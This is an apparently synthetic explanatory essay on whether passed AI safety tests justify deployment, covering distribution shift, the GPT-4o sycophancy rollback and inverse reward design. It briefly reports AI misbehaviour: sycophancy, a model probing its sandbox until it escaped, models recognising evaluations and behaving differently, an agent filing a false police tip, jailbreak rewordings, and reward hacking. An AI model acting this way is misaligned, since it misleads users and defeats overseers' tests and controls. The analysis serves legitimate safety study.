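# Whether passing safety tests justifies deploying an AI system in new conditions

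## What a passed safety test claims

Companies that build AI systems test them for safety before release. The developers choose test scenarios, score how the system behaves in them, and pass it if the score meets a threshold that they or a regulator set beforehand. Once deployed, the system will face situations that were not in the test, so deciding to deploy it means inferring how it will behave in use from how it behaved in the test.

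In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, one of the language models behind its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update generally did well on fixed sets of test questions, and the small number of users who were given it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway and finished the rollout on 25 April, but began to withdraw it on 28 April because it flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them on to impulsive acts. On the day of the launch, what could OpenAI justifiably have concluded from the good results about conversations that the tests did not contain?

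"The model passed" can mean any of three claims, which makes it easy to establish one and announce another. The weakest is that the system behaved well in the test scenarios. A stronger claim is that it behaves well in similar scenarios, including ones the developers could have written but didn't. The strongest, which a company needs before a launch, is that the system will behave well in deployment. Only this last claim supports a licence, meaning the conclusion that people may use the system under stated conditions.

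Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for covert misbehaviour, plans to examine inside OpenAI whether strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) bring out attempts by the models to subvert their developers' intentions. Its plan, quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, separately lists the claim that models have made no such attempts during internal use.

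### What the score measures

Even the claim about the test's own scenarios assumes that the score measured what the developers care about. This assumption is easier to state with terms from reinforcement learning, a training method that OpenAI used on GPT-4o. The environment is whatever the system acts on and gets responses from. For a chatbot, this is the user, the conversation so far and any tools. A policy is the system's rule of behaviour, which gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in each situation. A reward function assigns a number to what the system does, and training changes the policy so that actions with higher numbers become more likely. OpenAI has the model write responses to a prompt, rates them with a set of reward signals, and updates the model towards the higher-rated ones.

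Developers would like the number to express what they actually want. A numerical statement of that is the true reward, and they may be unable to write it down. The reward they do write down is a proxy reward, which they choose because it worked in the situations they considered. For the April update OpenAI added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. As proxies go this is a reasonable one, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But user feedback can also favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. (A proxy and the situations its authors had in mind are also evidence about the true reward, which is the starting point of a method known as inverse reward design.)

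Testing has the same weakness. The A/B test used real users asking real questions, so its inputs were about as close to deployment as test inputs get. It still misled OpenAI, because it measured whether people liked the answers, and no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy. Testing on ten times as many users would probably have produced the same favourable result with a smaller margin of error.

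*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) discusses, under the heading of construct validity, the grounds for thinking that a measurement or an output means what people take it to mean. Its example is a hiring system that predicts how long employees will stay in a job. An employer who reads a forecast of a short stay as a sign of poor diligence is inferring something the system didn't measure, however accurate the forecast, because people also leave jobs over working conditions or better offers.

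### From tested scenarios to untested ones

If the scoring is sound, a pass is also evidence about other situations, and people usually express the strength of that evidence in probabilities. A prior is the probability someone gives to a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and a posterior is the probability after taking it into account.

Suppose a developer thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that a safe system would certainly pass a given test while an unsafe one would pass half the time. The odds of unsafe to safe start at 1 to 1. A pass multiplies them by the ratio of the two chances of passing, 0.5 to 1, so the odds become 1 to 2 and the probability that the system is unsafe falls from one half to one third. If an unsafe system were also certain to pass, a pass would not change the probability at all. Some real tests have moved towards this condition. In the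 system card for ChatGPT agent (a system card is the safety document a developer publishes with a model), OpenAI noted that its recent models score close to perfectly on its standard test for disallowed content, and that the test no longer gives a useful signal of incremental changes in safety.

Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs applies this rule for updating odds to AI safety tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets three requirements for any inference from test performance to behaviour under conditions that the test did not include:

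1. Statistical sufficiency: the test has enough trials to tell a real difference in safety from chance.
2. Distributional validity: the test inputs represent the inputs of deployment.
3. Structural generalization: the robustness that the system showed extends beyond the particular items in the test.

Enough trials can support the claim about similar scenarios, provided they are roughly independent draws from that set of scenarios. Rarer harms require more trials. The trials cannot by themselves support the claim about deployment, and Kaur gives a short argument for this. Let Q be the mix of situations in the test and P the mix in deployment, and let h be 1 where the system does harm and 0 where it does not. A test with no harmful outputs puts an upper limit, at some level of confidence, on the average of h over Q. It puts no limit on the average over P, because the harmful situations may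 be very rare in Q and very common in P.

Suppose a system does harm in every conversation longer than two hours and in no others. Such conversations make up one in 100,000 of the situations from which the testers draw, but nine in ten of the conversations in use. A test of 520 scenarios would find no harm more than 99% of the time, even though the system would do harm in 90% of its real conversations.

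A difference between P and Q is called distribution shift, and reasoning across it requires an assumption that connects the two. One sufficient assumption is that no kind of situation is more than ten times as common in deployment as in the tests, and that the system responds to each kind in the same way in both. The rate of harm in deployment then cannot exceed ten times the rate in the tests. Finding out whether ten is the right limit, or whether any limit holds, requires knowledge of deployment that the test results do not contain.

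There is some reason to doubt that common safety benchmarks closely resemble real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely cited collections of harmful requests, with 9,089 queries that real users had typed to chatbots. On a similarity measure based on the words used, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 when compared with each other and 0.057 when compared with the users' queries. A second measure, which uses a neural network to compare sentences, gave 0.19 and 0.055. So the two benchmarks do not represent ordinary traffic. They may still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended. Kaur makes no claim about this because Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

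A mismatch can also make a system look worse than it is. In the system card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI warned that error rates on its "Production Benchmarks" did not represent average traffic, because it had built those tests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well.

The requirement that robustness extend beyond the test items concerns what the system has learned. A model may refuse a dangerous request in the testers' wording but comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense, translates it, encodes it or makes it part of a role-play. Kaur cites published attacks of all these kinds and asks developers to report, alongside the main score, how consistently a model responds to rewordings and how much more often unfamiliar kinds of attack succeed than familiar ones. A test can also mislead developers when no one is attacking the model. Mukundan and colleagues point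 out that when developers randomly split one dataset into training and test sets, both may contain the same accidental cue, and a model that relies on the cue will do well without having the competence the test was supposed to demonstrate.

### How deployment differs from testing

Deployment conditions include what users type, who the users are, which tools and permissions the system has, how long its tasks run, and the environment it runs in. A test can differ from these conditions in at least five ways.

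- Inputs and users change. By the time of the GPT-4o update people were turning to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had seen less of a year earlier and had not treated as a primary focus.
- The system gets tools and permissions that act on the world. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the company Anthropic, was working through example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).
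- Tasks run longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed-off computing environment that was supposed to contain it, where earlier models had given up.
- The developer changes the model after the test. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each with new training.
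- The system takes itself to be under test, or does not. OpenAI researchers compared six models on a safety test and in similar real coding work. The models' written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of the test runs and in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real ones, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

All six models in that comparison behaved worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although Infobae adds that the researchers could match test cases to real ones only approximately. This is the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they thought they were being tested. A developer who knows that a model can recognise tests therefore cannot tell from that alone whether to adjust its score up or down.

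These differences do not all need the same fix. New users, new tools and longer tasks change the environment but not the model's policy, so developers can in principle cover them by testing on a better selection of situations. OpenAI did roughly this with its long-running model. It suspended internal access, built new evaluations from the failures it had seen, and restored limited access under monitoring. It also concluded that test conditions will never perfectly match conditions of use.

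Updating a model replaces its policy, so earlier test results are evidence about a different system, and their relevance to the new one depends on how much the update changed. Small changes can add up to a large one, as in the GPT-4o case, where each change in the April update had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually. Even if the policy stays the same, test results may not carry over to deployment when the system can recognise tests. Such a system may respond differently to signs of a test, so a scenario that copies a real situation except for one such sign is, for that system, a different situation.

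Developers can nonetheless make an individual scenario much more trustworthy by calibrating it. To do this, they confirm that its expected behaviour and pass mark match their own judgement of what a good system would do in the conditions it covers and how far short of that a system may fall. This check covers only the conditions they had in mind when they made it.

Mukundan and colleagues discuss a medical test that did well on this count. In 2016 Gulshan and colleagues evaluated a system that uses photographs of the back of the eye to detect cases of diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, that are serious enough to refer to a specialist. Measured against the judgement of ophthalmologists, the system missed few cases and raised few false alarms. The disease also leaves visible signs on the retina, which is a clinical reason to think that the photographs and the doctors' labels captured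 it. This evidence supports using the system to detect the disease in such photographs. The evaluation did not examine whether the system can guide referrals or treatment in a particular clinic, where the images may be poorer and the patients different, and Mukundan and colleagues would have regulators permit reliance on it only within the scope that the evidence supports.

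## Inferring what developers want from the reward and tests they chose

Developers can calibrate a scenario only if they know what they want in the conditions it covers. For conditions they never considered, the best evidence of their wishes may be what they have already written, such as a reward function or a set of tests. Inverse reward design (IRD) is a method for inferring those wishes from a reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduces it with the example of Alice, an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass where possible. In use, the robot encounters lava. Alice trained its terrain detector on other surfaces, so the robot computes an arbitrary reward for lava and may drive into it.

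The authors propose that the robot treat Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants, interpreted in light of the environment she wrote it for. That environment had no lava, so adding a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour there. The absence of a penalty is therefore no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

### The designer's problem and its inverse

IRD starts from what the authors, following earlier work by Singh and others, call the reward design problem. It has four parts:

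- the true reward
- a world model, which describes the states of the training environment and how actions change them, but assigns no rewards
- the set of proxy rewards that the designer could write
- an agent model, which predicts how the robot will behave in that world under each proxy

The designer looks for a proxy reward for which the system's predicted behaviour earns a high true reward. A proxy can meet this goal perfectly even if it differs from the true reward, as long as the differences never affect behaviour in the training environment.

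In the inverse problem, the robot has the designer's proxy, the training environment, the agent model and a range of candidates for the true reward, and it must work backwards to assign a probability to each candidate. The method assumes that the designer is more likely to choose a proxy the better the behaviour it leads to in the training environment, as measured by the true reward. It doesn't assume that she thought about any other environment.

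Some engineers do work this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) includes researchers' accounts of how they designed the rewards in eight publications on self-driving. In all eight cases, they wrote a simple weighted sum and adjusted it by trial and error until the learning algorithm found a satisfactory policy.

To turn the assumption into probabilities, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe each trajectory, meaning the robot's whole path, by a list of features such as the number of steps on grass. A reward is a list of weights, one per feature, and the reward for a trajectory is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. Write w for the true weights and v for the weights in the proxy. Let F(v) be the average features of the trajectories that the robot follows in the training environment when it pursues v. The product w·F(v) is then the true value of the behaviour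 that the proxy produces. The probability that a designer with aim w writes proxy v, known as the likelihood, is

Pr(v | w) = exp(β × w·F(v)) / Z(w)

The normalising constant Z(w) is the sum of exp(β × w·F(u)) over every proxy u that the designer could have written, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The parameter β represents how good she is at choosing a proxy. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she becomes more and more likely to pick the best one. Whoever applies the method has to choose β.

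By Bayes' rule, the posterior Pr(w | v) is proportional to Pr(v | w) × Pr(w), where Pr(w) is the prior probability of the aim w.

### A calculation with lava

Suppose that Alice has one of two possible aims. Either lava costs nothing or it costs 10, and in both cases a detour around it costs 4. She can write two proxies, one neutral about lava and one that penalises it by 10, and the robot always takes the best route for the proxy it has. On a map where lava lies across the direct route, the neutral proxy makes the robot cross and the lava-averse proxy makes it go round. The true values are:

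| Alice's aim | Robot crosses | Robot detours |
|---|---|---|
| Lava costs 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Lava costs 10 | −10 | −4 |

Now suppose Alice wrote the neutral proxy on a map without lava. Both proxies would have sent the robot along the same path, so she would choose each with probability one half, whatever her aim. Her choice therefore gives the robot no evidence about her aim, and its posterior equals its prior. If it started out thinking there was an even chance that Alice minded lava, it should still think so.

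If Alice had tested a map with lava and kept the neutral proxy anyway, her choice would be strong evidence that she doesn't mind lava. With β = 1, a designer who minds lava would keep the neutral proxy with probability exp(−10) / (exp(−10) + exp(−4)), or about 0.0025. A designer who doesn't mind lava would keep it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−4)), or about 0.98. With even priors, the posterior probability that Alice minds lava would therefore be about 0.0025.

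Alice wrote the same reward function in both cases, so a robot that ignored where she had tested it could not tell the cases apart. The probability that she wants the robot to avoid lava drops to about 0.05 with β = 0.5, but only to about 0.37 with β = 0.1, because a lower β means a more careless designer, who might well have left the wrong proxy in place.

### The normalising constant

With two proxies, Z(w) is a sum of two terms, but it becomes hard to compute when there are many. The sum has a term for every proxy the designer could have written, and each term contains F(u), so the robot has to solve a planning problem to find out what it would have done under that proxy. The paper's harder experiments use 50 features to describe terrain. If each weight could take only ten values, there would be 10^50 proxies to plan for. When weights vary continuously, the sum becomes an integral that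 is infeasible to compute exactly.

Leaving the constant out would distort the posterior. Another candidate for Alice's aim might give lava no penalty and add a bonus of 5 to every completed trip. The same routes are best under this aim and the plain lava-neutral one, so no choice of proxy should favour one over the other. Without normalisation and with β = 1, the aim with the bonus would be exp(5), or about 148, times more likely, only because it assigns high values to everything. Dividing by Z(w) cancels the bonus, since the bonus multiplies every term of the sum by the same factor.

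One of the two approximations in "Inverse Reward Design" draws a limited number of proxies at random, plans for each, and adds up those terms in place of the full sum. This worked better when the proxies included the candidate aim itself.

The other approximation borrows from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. It replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories, raised to the power β. In effect, the robot works out how it would behave in the training environment under Alice's proxy, treats this behaviour as if she had demonstrated it β times, and infers her aim from the demonstrations. In the lava example with β = 1, this gives the same answer as the full calculation, because each of the two proxies produces a different one of the two routes. The two calculations generally differ, but the approximation shows that IRD treats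 the proxy only as information about which behaviour is good in the environment where the designer tried it.

### Planning for the worst case

After computing its posterior, the robot still has to choose a route. Suppose it gives the lava-averse aim a prior probability of 0.2 and Alice never tested lava, so the posterior is also 0.2. If the robot minimizes expected loss, it crosses the lava, because crossing has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2 and the detour has a loss of 4. It would cross whenever the probability of lava aversion was below 0.4. If it plans for the worst case, it takes the detour, because the possible loss of 10 from crossing is greater than the certain loss of 4.

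Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use worst-case planning because averaging discards the uncertainty in the inference. Planning on the average of many possible rewards is the same as planning with one average reward. Their robot instead draws a set of possible rewards from the posterior and picks the trajectory with the highest worst-case reward across that set.

The robot guards only against the aims that appear in a sample of 50 draws from its posterior. If it guarded against every aim with nonzero probability, it would avoid lava forever, even after Alice had tested the lava and found it harmless. The lava-averse aim is virtually certain to appear in the sample if its posterior probability is 0.2. At 0.0025, it appears only about 12% of the time, and otherwise the robot crosses the lava. A developer's test can therefore make the robot less cautious as well as more cautious.

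Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, which averaging does not. The figures in the lava example count a trip over familiar ground as zero. The robot could instead count crossing the lava as zero under both aims. The detour would then be worth −4 if Alice doesn't mind lava and +6 if she does. Its worst case would be −4, compared with 0 for crossing, so the robot would now cross, although nobody's preferences have changed.

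The paper compares three reference points: the robot's starting state, its average behaviour in training, and the typical range of trajectories available to it. Average behaviour in training worked best, which the paper attributes to the similarity of the training and test maps.

They also had to decide whether to choose the worst-case aim once per trajectory or separately at every step. Choosing at every step is more cautious, since the robot can guard against a different aim on each square, and it was also much more robust. They suggest this is because a small sample may contain no single aim that penalises every dangerous kind of square, even though it contains a suitable penalty for each.

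### The Lavaland experiments

"Inverse Reward Design" tested the whole procedure in simulated grids called Lavaland, where a robot moves in four directions over dirt, grass, lava and target squares. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The paper measured the proportion of runs in which the robot touched lava and compared it with the proportion for a robot that took the proxy literally.

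Two simple variants gave the robot ready-made indicators of terrain. The side-effect variant had one indicator for each terrain type, including lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the posterior did not constrain that weight.

The reward-hacking variant tested a different failure, in which a system earns reward in a way its designer did not intend. Two sensors each reported whether a square was grass, dirt or target, and in training they always agreed. On the test maps, the first sensor read lava as grass and the second read it as target. A robot that literally followed a proxy reward based on the second sensor would head for the lava. Under IRD, a reward based on the first sensor was just as likely as the proxy to be what the designer intended, so worst-case planning sent the robot to a square that both sensors read as target.

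The two harder variants had no indicator for lava. Each type of terrain produced its own distribution of 50 raw measurements, and the designer intended a reward of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one variant, the researchers fitted a linear reward directly to the raw measurements, using 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. In the other, they trained a classifier to sort squares into those three types and attached the rewards to its output.

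IRD with worst-case planning reduced contact with lava in both simple variants, and the results with raw measurements were essentially as good. The classifier variant was much harder for every method. A classifier with no category for lava must assign it to another category, and on a map with many lava squares there is a fair chance that it labels at least one of them a target, which the literal robot then goes to. IRD did worse too, because a classifier's output is not a linear function of the measurements. IRD had to find a linear reward that explained the robot's behaviour on terrain the classifier had already sorted, and estimate how uncertain that reward was. With raw measurements the proxy was already linear, so finding a linear reward was easy.

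This is good evidence that the mechanism works, but rather weak evidence of how well it would work in practice. No human designer took part; the authors drew the proxies at random in the simple variants and set them by hand in the others. They also chose their planning method by comparing options on the same side-effect and reward-hacking set-ups, so the raw-measurement variant is a fairer test. The score measured only whether the robot avoided lava, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly.

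### Where the inference breaks down

The inference can only find an aim that is among its candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that linear rewards are a serious restriction, and give the example of describing terrain by its red, green and blue values. In their pictures, lava is red, grass is green and the target is yellow. No weighted sum of the three colour values can penalise both red and green but reward yellow, because yellow light is red plus green. Alice's real aim would therefore not be among the robot's candidates, and the robot would assign all its probability to wrong aims.

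The later paper *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) loosened the restriction. It used only linear proxies and still recovered a true reward with hundreds of interactions between features, although a program took the place of the human designer. Allowing more kinds of aim makes it more likely that the right one is included, but someone still has to list the possible aims and assign their priors. Those priors determine what the robot believes where the tests provide no evidence.

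Even with the right candidates, IRD does not infer preferences that the designer never expressed. In an example from Mindermann and colleagues, Alice wants an assistant to buy flights, and she would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid a night flight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks the best available flight, but never mentions night flights because the assistant has never wrongly chosen one. IRD correctly leaves open whether she dislikes them, and Mindermann and colleagues note that a person with the same information would struggle too. In their simulations, plain IRD stayed too uncertain to do well in new environments, so they have the designer compare further options.

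Another difficulty is the model of human error. The likelihood treats mistakes as noise and assumes that worse mistakes are rarer, but real designers make the same mistake repeatedly. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experts writing rewards and found that they tended to judge each action in each state by itself, although learning algorithms maximise the total reward over time. The resulting rewards specified the wrong task. The experts also overfitted their rewards, tuning them too closely to the conditions in which they were working.

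A small change to the lava calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Alice ran the lava map but never looked at the result, in which case she was equally likely to choose either proxy. After the test, the probability that she minds lava is then about 0.028, eleven times the earlier figure. Raising β barely lowers it. Even if Alice never errs when she pays attention, the probability is still 0.025, because she may not have paid attention. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their error model is simple, and name systematic errors and studies with human designers as future work.

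They also concede that worst-case planning avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so a robot that avoids unfamiliar squares will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. In the example with a prior of 0.2, the robot loses 4 on the detour every time to avoid an average loss of 2. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the loss of 10 represents a scratched wheel or a destroyed robot. The researchers expect that the robot will eventually ask the designer follow-up questions, using the posterior to choose what to ask about.

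Recent work has kept the distinction between true and proxy reward but changed the setting or the assumptions. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to language models that generate several answers and return the one that a learned reward model scores highest. In its formal setting, the reward model errs only along directions that its training data did not cover, which is another form of the lava problem. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also treats the true reward as unknown to the agent, but assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment. IRD instead assumes that the proxy depends on the training environment, since it interprets the reward Alice wrote in light of the environment she wrote it for.

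### Reading a test suite as evidence of intent

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the training environment to interpret the reward, but infer nothing from the designer's choice of that environment over others. Their reasoning can also apply to the choice of tests, though this goes beyond what they claim.

Much like Alice's proxy, the expected behaviour in a test reveals a preference only where the plausible aims would lead to different results. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a user who asks an AI system for a program that removes duplicates from a list of numbers. The user may want to keep one copy of each number, or to delete every number that occurs more than once. A test stating that 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 should become 1, 3, 4 shows that the user wants the second. Programs for either aim would pass a test on a list without repeats, just as both of Alice's aims are consistent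 with a map without lava. Lahiri treats tests as partial statements of intent that a machine can check, and notes that only the user can confirm that they are right.

The scenarios developers chose to test are also evidence of what they want. Suppose that developers who think of a hazard include a test for it 90% of the time if they care about it and 5% of the time if they don't. Let t be the probability that they thought of the hazard, and assume it is the same for both groups. If a test is present, the odds that they care rise by a factor of 0.9t / 0.05t = 18, regardless of t. If a test is absent, how much we learn depends almost entirely on t. Starting from even odds, the probability that they care falls to about 0.10 if they were certain to think of the hazard, but only to about 0.48 if there was a one in ten chance that they did. An omission may therefore be due to indifference or oversight,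 and we can tell which only if we know how the developers drew up their tests.

When people choose examples to inform someone, the examples they leave out are also evidence of what they mean. *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that infers a program from a user's examples by taking into account why the user would have chosen them. In the paper's smallest illustration, a person has in mind an unbroken segment on a row of four cells and marks the second and third cells as filled. Four segments fit, and a literal reader gives each a probability of 0.25. A reader who assumes that the examples were chosen to be informative gives 0.31 to the segment that covers only those two cells and 0.19 to the one that covers all four, because someone who meant the longer segment would probably have marked an end of it.

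Small differences like the one in that example added up when people used such a system. Pu and colleagues asked 48 people to convey coloured patterns to a literal program and to one that reasoned about their choices. Participants needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the second program, and 77% found it easier to work with. Several noticed that it could infer the size of a pattern from its corners, while the literal program also needed the empty space outside marked. *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (2023) reports a similar result for text patterns. Users of a literal system had to invent examples of what they did not want, which they found hard, while users of the other system did as well with positive examples alone.

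People interpret designed objects in the same way. In *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026) asked 60 participants to place keys in small grid-like rooms so that someone else could guess which door each key opened. Another 50 participants did the guessing. When a key was equally far from two doors, the guessers favoured the door that had no better place for its key nearby. A model based on reasoning about a helpful designer matched their ratings somewhat better than one based only on distance (correlations of 0.95 and 0.91). The researchers tuned both models to the same responses the models were predicting, so both figures probably overstate the models' accuracy.

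In all these studies, the person choosing the examples knew the options and was trying to be understood. A safety team, however, writes many of its tests to find faults, takes others from public benchmarks, and adds some because a regulator requires them. OpenAI chose the cases in its "Production Benchmarks" partly because existing models handled them badly. Treating every test as a deliberate statement of what the developers want would overstate what they meant.

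Inferring developers' wishes from what they left out is the greater danger. A system would have been wrong to infer from the missing sycophancy test for the GPT-4o update that OpenAI did not care about sycophancy. Experts overlook things in much smaller specifications too. Lahiri describes one for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and forbade repeats, and expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". An automated check found that a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. The reviewers had overlooked this possibility and did not want such a program.

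Tests can also reveal what developers want but left out of the reward. For *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts wrote rewards for simulated driving. The researchers had no true reward for comparison, so they counted violations of seven criteria, including collisions and leaving the track, which they had deliberately excluded from the features the experts used to build their rewards. A robot with access to such criteria would have evidence of intent that the reward lacks. In this study, though, the criteria expressed the researchers' idea of good driving, which may not have matched each expert's. Evidence from several environments is easier to combine when the designer writes a separate proxy reward for each. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) proposes this approach and combines the proxies using the likelihood from IRD.

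Language models already fill gaps in what developers write, with mixed success. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, such as giving travel advice, and wrote prompts that each omitted half of a task's requirements. They observe that a developer who omits a requirement is at least as likely to have missed it as not to care about it. In 41.1% of cases, the three models they tested (GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3) met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for requirements about format and 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in certain circumstances.

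Newer models may well do better, since o3-mini already filled more gaps than Llama 3.3. The pattern is still a concern for anyone relying on models to infer unstated wishes, because the conditional requirements most resemble the lava example. Models may also meet the other requirements without inferring much. Yang and colleagues think models meet format requirements because their makers trained general habits into them, in which case the models would meet those requirements even for a developer who didn't want them. These habits change between versions. After one update, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it. Stating every requirement doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the models followed each one less reliably as the list grew.

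A model can also represent what someone wants without acting on it. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied messages in which people share something they have made, hoping for either recognition or criticism. A simple classifier trained on the internal activations of six open models distinguished the two wishes almost perfectly. When the wish was only implied, for example because the object was a birthday present for the sender's mother, the classifier's accuracy was between 87% and 95%. Yet three of the models often offered criticism to people who wanted recognition. One of them, a small Qwen model, followed that wish only 65% of the time, which rose to 98% when Kwon shifted its activations along a direction associated with the wish. The messages were short, and most of the models were far smaller than those that companies deploy, so the gap between representing a wish and following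 it may differ in deployed systems. But a system that correctly infers its developers' aims from their tests could still fail to follow those aims, or could use the same inference to work out what the scorer rewards.

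## Choosing new scenarios to resolve what the developers meant

IRD can leave several aims possible, and more evidence of the same kind won't narrow them down. Alice could approve the robot's behaviour on a thousand maps of grass and dirt without revealing whether she minds lava, because she would approve either way. To tell the aims apart, the robot needs a scenario in which they lead to different behaviour, such as a map with lava across the direct route.

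Alice could draw that map herself if she thought of lava, but then she would probably have mentioned lava in the reward. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to have the system find such scenarios and ask her about them. The purpose is to learn what she wants, not to certify a finished system.

### How much an answer would reveal

A common rule is to choose the scenario with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one in which the designer's answer should most reduce the uncertainty about her aim. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possibilities and p is the probability of each. An even chance between two aims has an entropy of one bit, and certainty has an entropy of zero. If w is the true reward and a is the designer's answer in scenario M, the expected gain is

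I(M) = H(w) − E[H(w | a)]

H(w) is the present uncertainty about her aim. The other term is the uncertainty that would remain after her answer, averaged over the answers she might give. The same quantity can be calculated from the answers as H(a) − E[H(a | w)], which is how unpredictable her answer is now minus how unpredictable it would be to someone who knew her aim.

Suppose Alice is equally likely to have either of the two aims, and that β = 1. The robot can show her a map with lava in a far corner or a map with lava across the direct route. For either map, she chooses between the lava-neutral proxy and the lava-averse one.

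| Bits | Lava in the corner | Lava across the route |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about her choice | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Uncertainty about her choice if her aim were known | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Expected information gain | 0 | 0.92 |

With lava in the corner, both proxies send the robot along the same path, so Alice chooses between them at random and her choice gives the robot no information. A robot that picked the map on which it was least sure of her answer would slightly prefer this one, because her choice on the other map is a little more predictable. The information gained also depends on how carefully she chooses. At β = 0.1, the map with lava across the route yields only 0.04 bits.

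### A separate reward for each environment

A simple way to get evidence from several scenarios is to ask for a reward in each. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan address a common problem, which is that adjusting a reward to fix a robot's behaviour in one environment can break its behaviour in another. They let the designer write a separate proxy reward for each environment, and these proxies don't have to agree.

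The method takes the environments M₁ to M_N and their proxies v₁ to v_N, and returns a posterior over the true reward:

Pr(w | v₁, …, v_N) ∝ Pr(w) × Pr(v₁ | w, M₁) × … × Pr(v_N | w, M_N)

The posterior multiplies the prior by one inverse reward design (IRD) likelihood for each environment. A proxy reward for a map without lava has the same likelihood whether or not Alice minds lava, so she can safely ignore lava there. The robot then plans with the average reward under the posterior, although it could plan for the worst case instead.

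Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that, given the true reward, a mistake in one proxy doesn't make the same mistake more likely in the next. But the experts Booth and colleagues observed repeated their mistakes. If Alice leaves the neutral proxy in place on two lava maps, multiplying lowers the probability that she minds lava from about one in 400 after the first map to about one in 160,000 after the second. But if she didn't look at the results either time, the second map should not have changed the probability.

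Ratner and colleagues compared their method with writing one reward for all environments at once. Thirty people recruited online used sliders to set rewards for five grid worlds, and another 60 did the same for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a table and a vase. The researchers measured regret, the true reward the robot loses compared with the best it could have done, in environments the participants had not seen. Across the two studies, separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret. Part of the benefit could have come from treating the rewards as evidence instead of taking them literally, so the researchers also applied IRD to the single reward, but separate rewards still did better.

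Three further experiments, with 80 people each, varied the environments. Separate rewards helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. When an environment contained all five, the designer had to weigh them all at once with either method, and the two methods did about equally well. Environments in which few rewards produced the desired path were generally harder to design for but more informative, since a reward that worked there was more likely to be close to the true one.

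All these participants saw the path the robot was supposed to take and had to find a reward that produced it. This let the researchers calculate regret, but it means the studies measured how well people can express an aim they have been given, not whether they know what they want in an unfamiliar situation. The designer also has to choose the environments, and the researchers leave how to choose them well to future work.

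### Comparing rewards in one environment

Mindermann and colleagues turn reward design into a series of multiple-choice questions. Their method, Active Inverse Reward Design, needs one training environment, a prior over true rewards and a pool of proxies. Each round has three steps:

1. The system picks a small set of proxies for which the designer's choice has a high expected information gain.
2. The designer looks at the behaviour that each proxy produces and chooses the best.
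3. The system updates its posterior with the IRD likelihood, treating the small set as all the proxies she could have written.

Restricting the set simplifies the computation, because the normalising constant has only a few terms. It also provides information that plain IRD cannot get. A designer who chooses freely from five proxies can reveal only her favourite, but comparing them in pairs can reveal her full ranking, which is one of 120 possible orderings.

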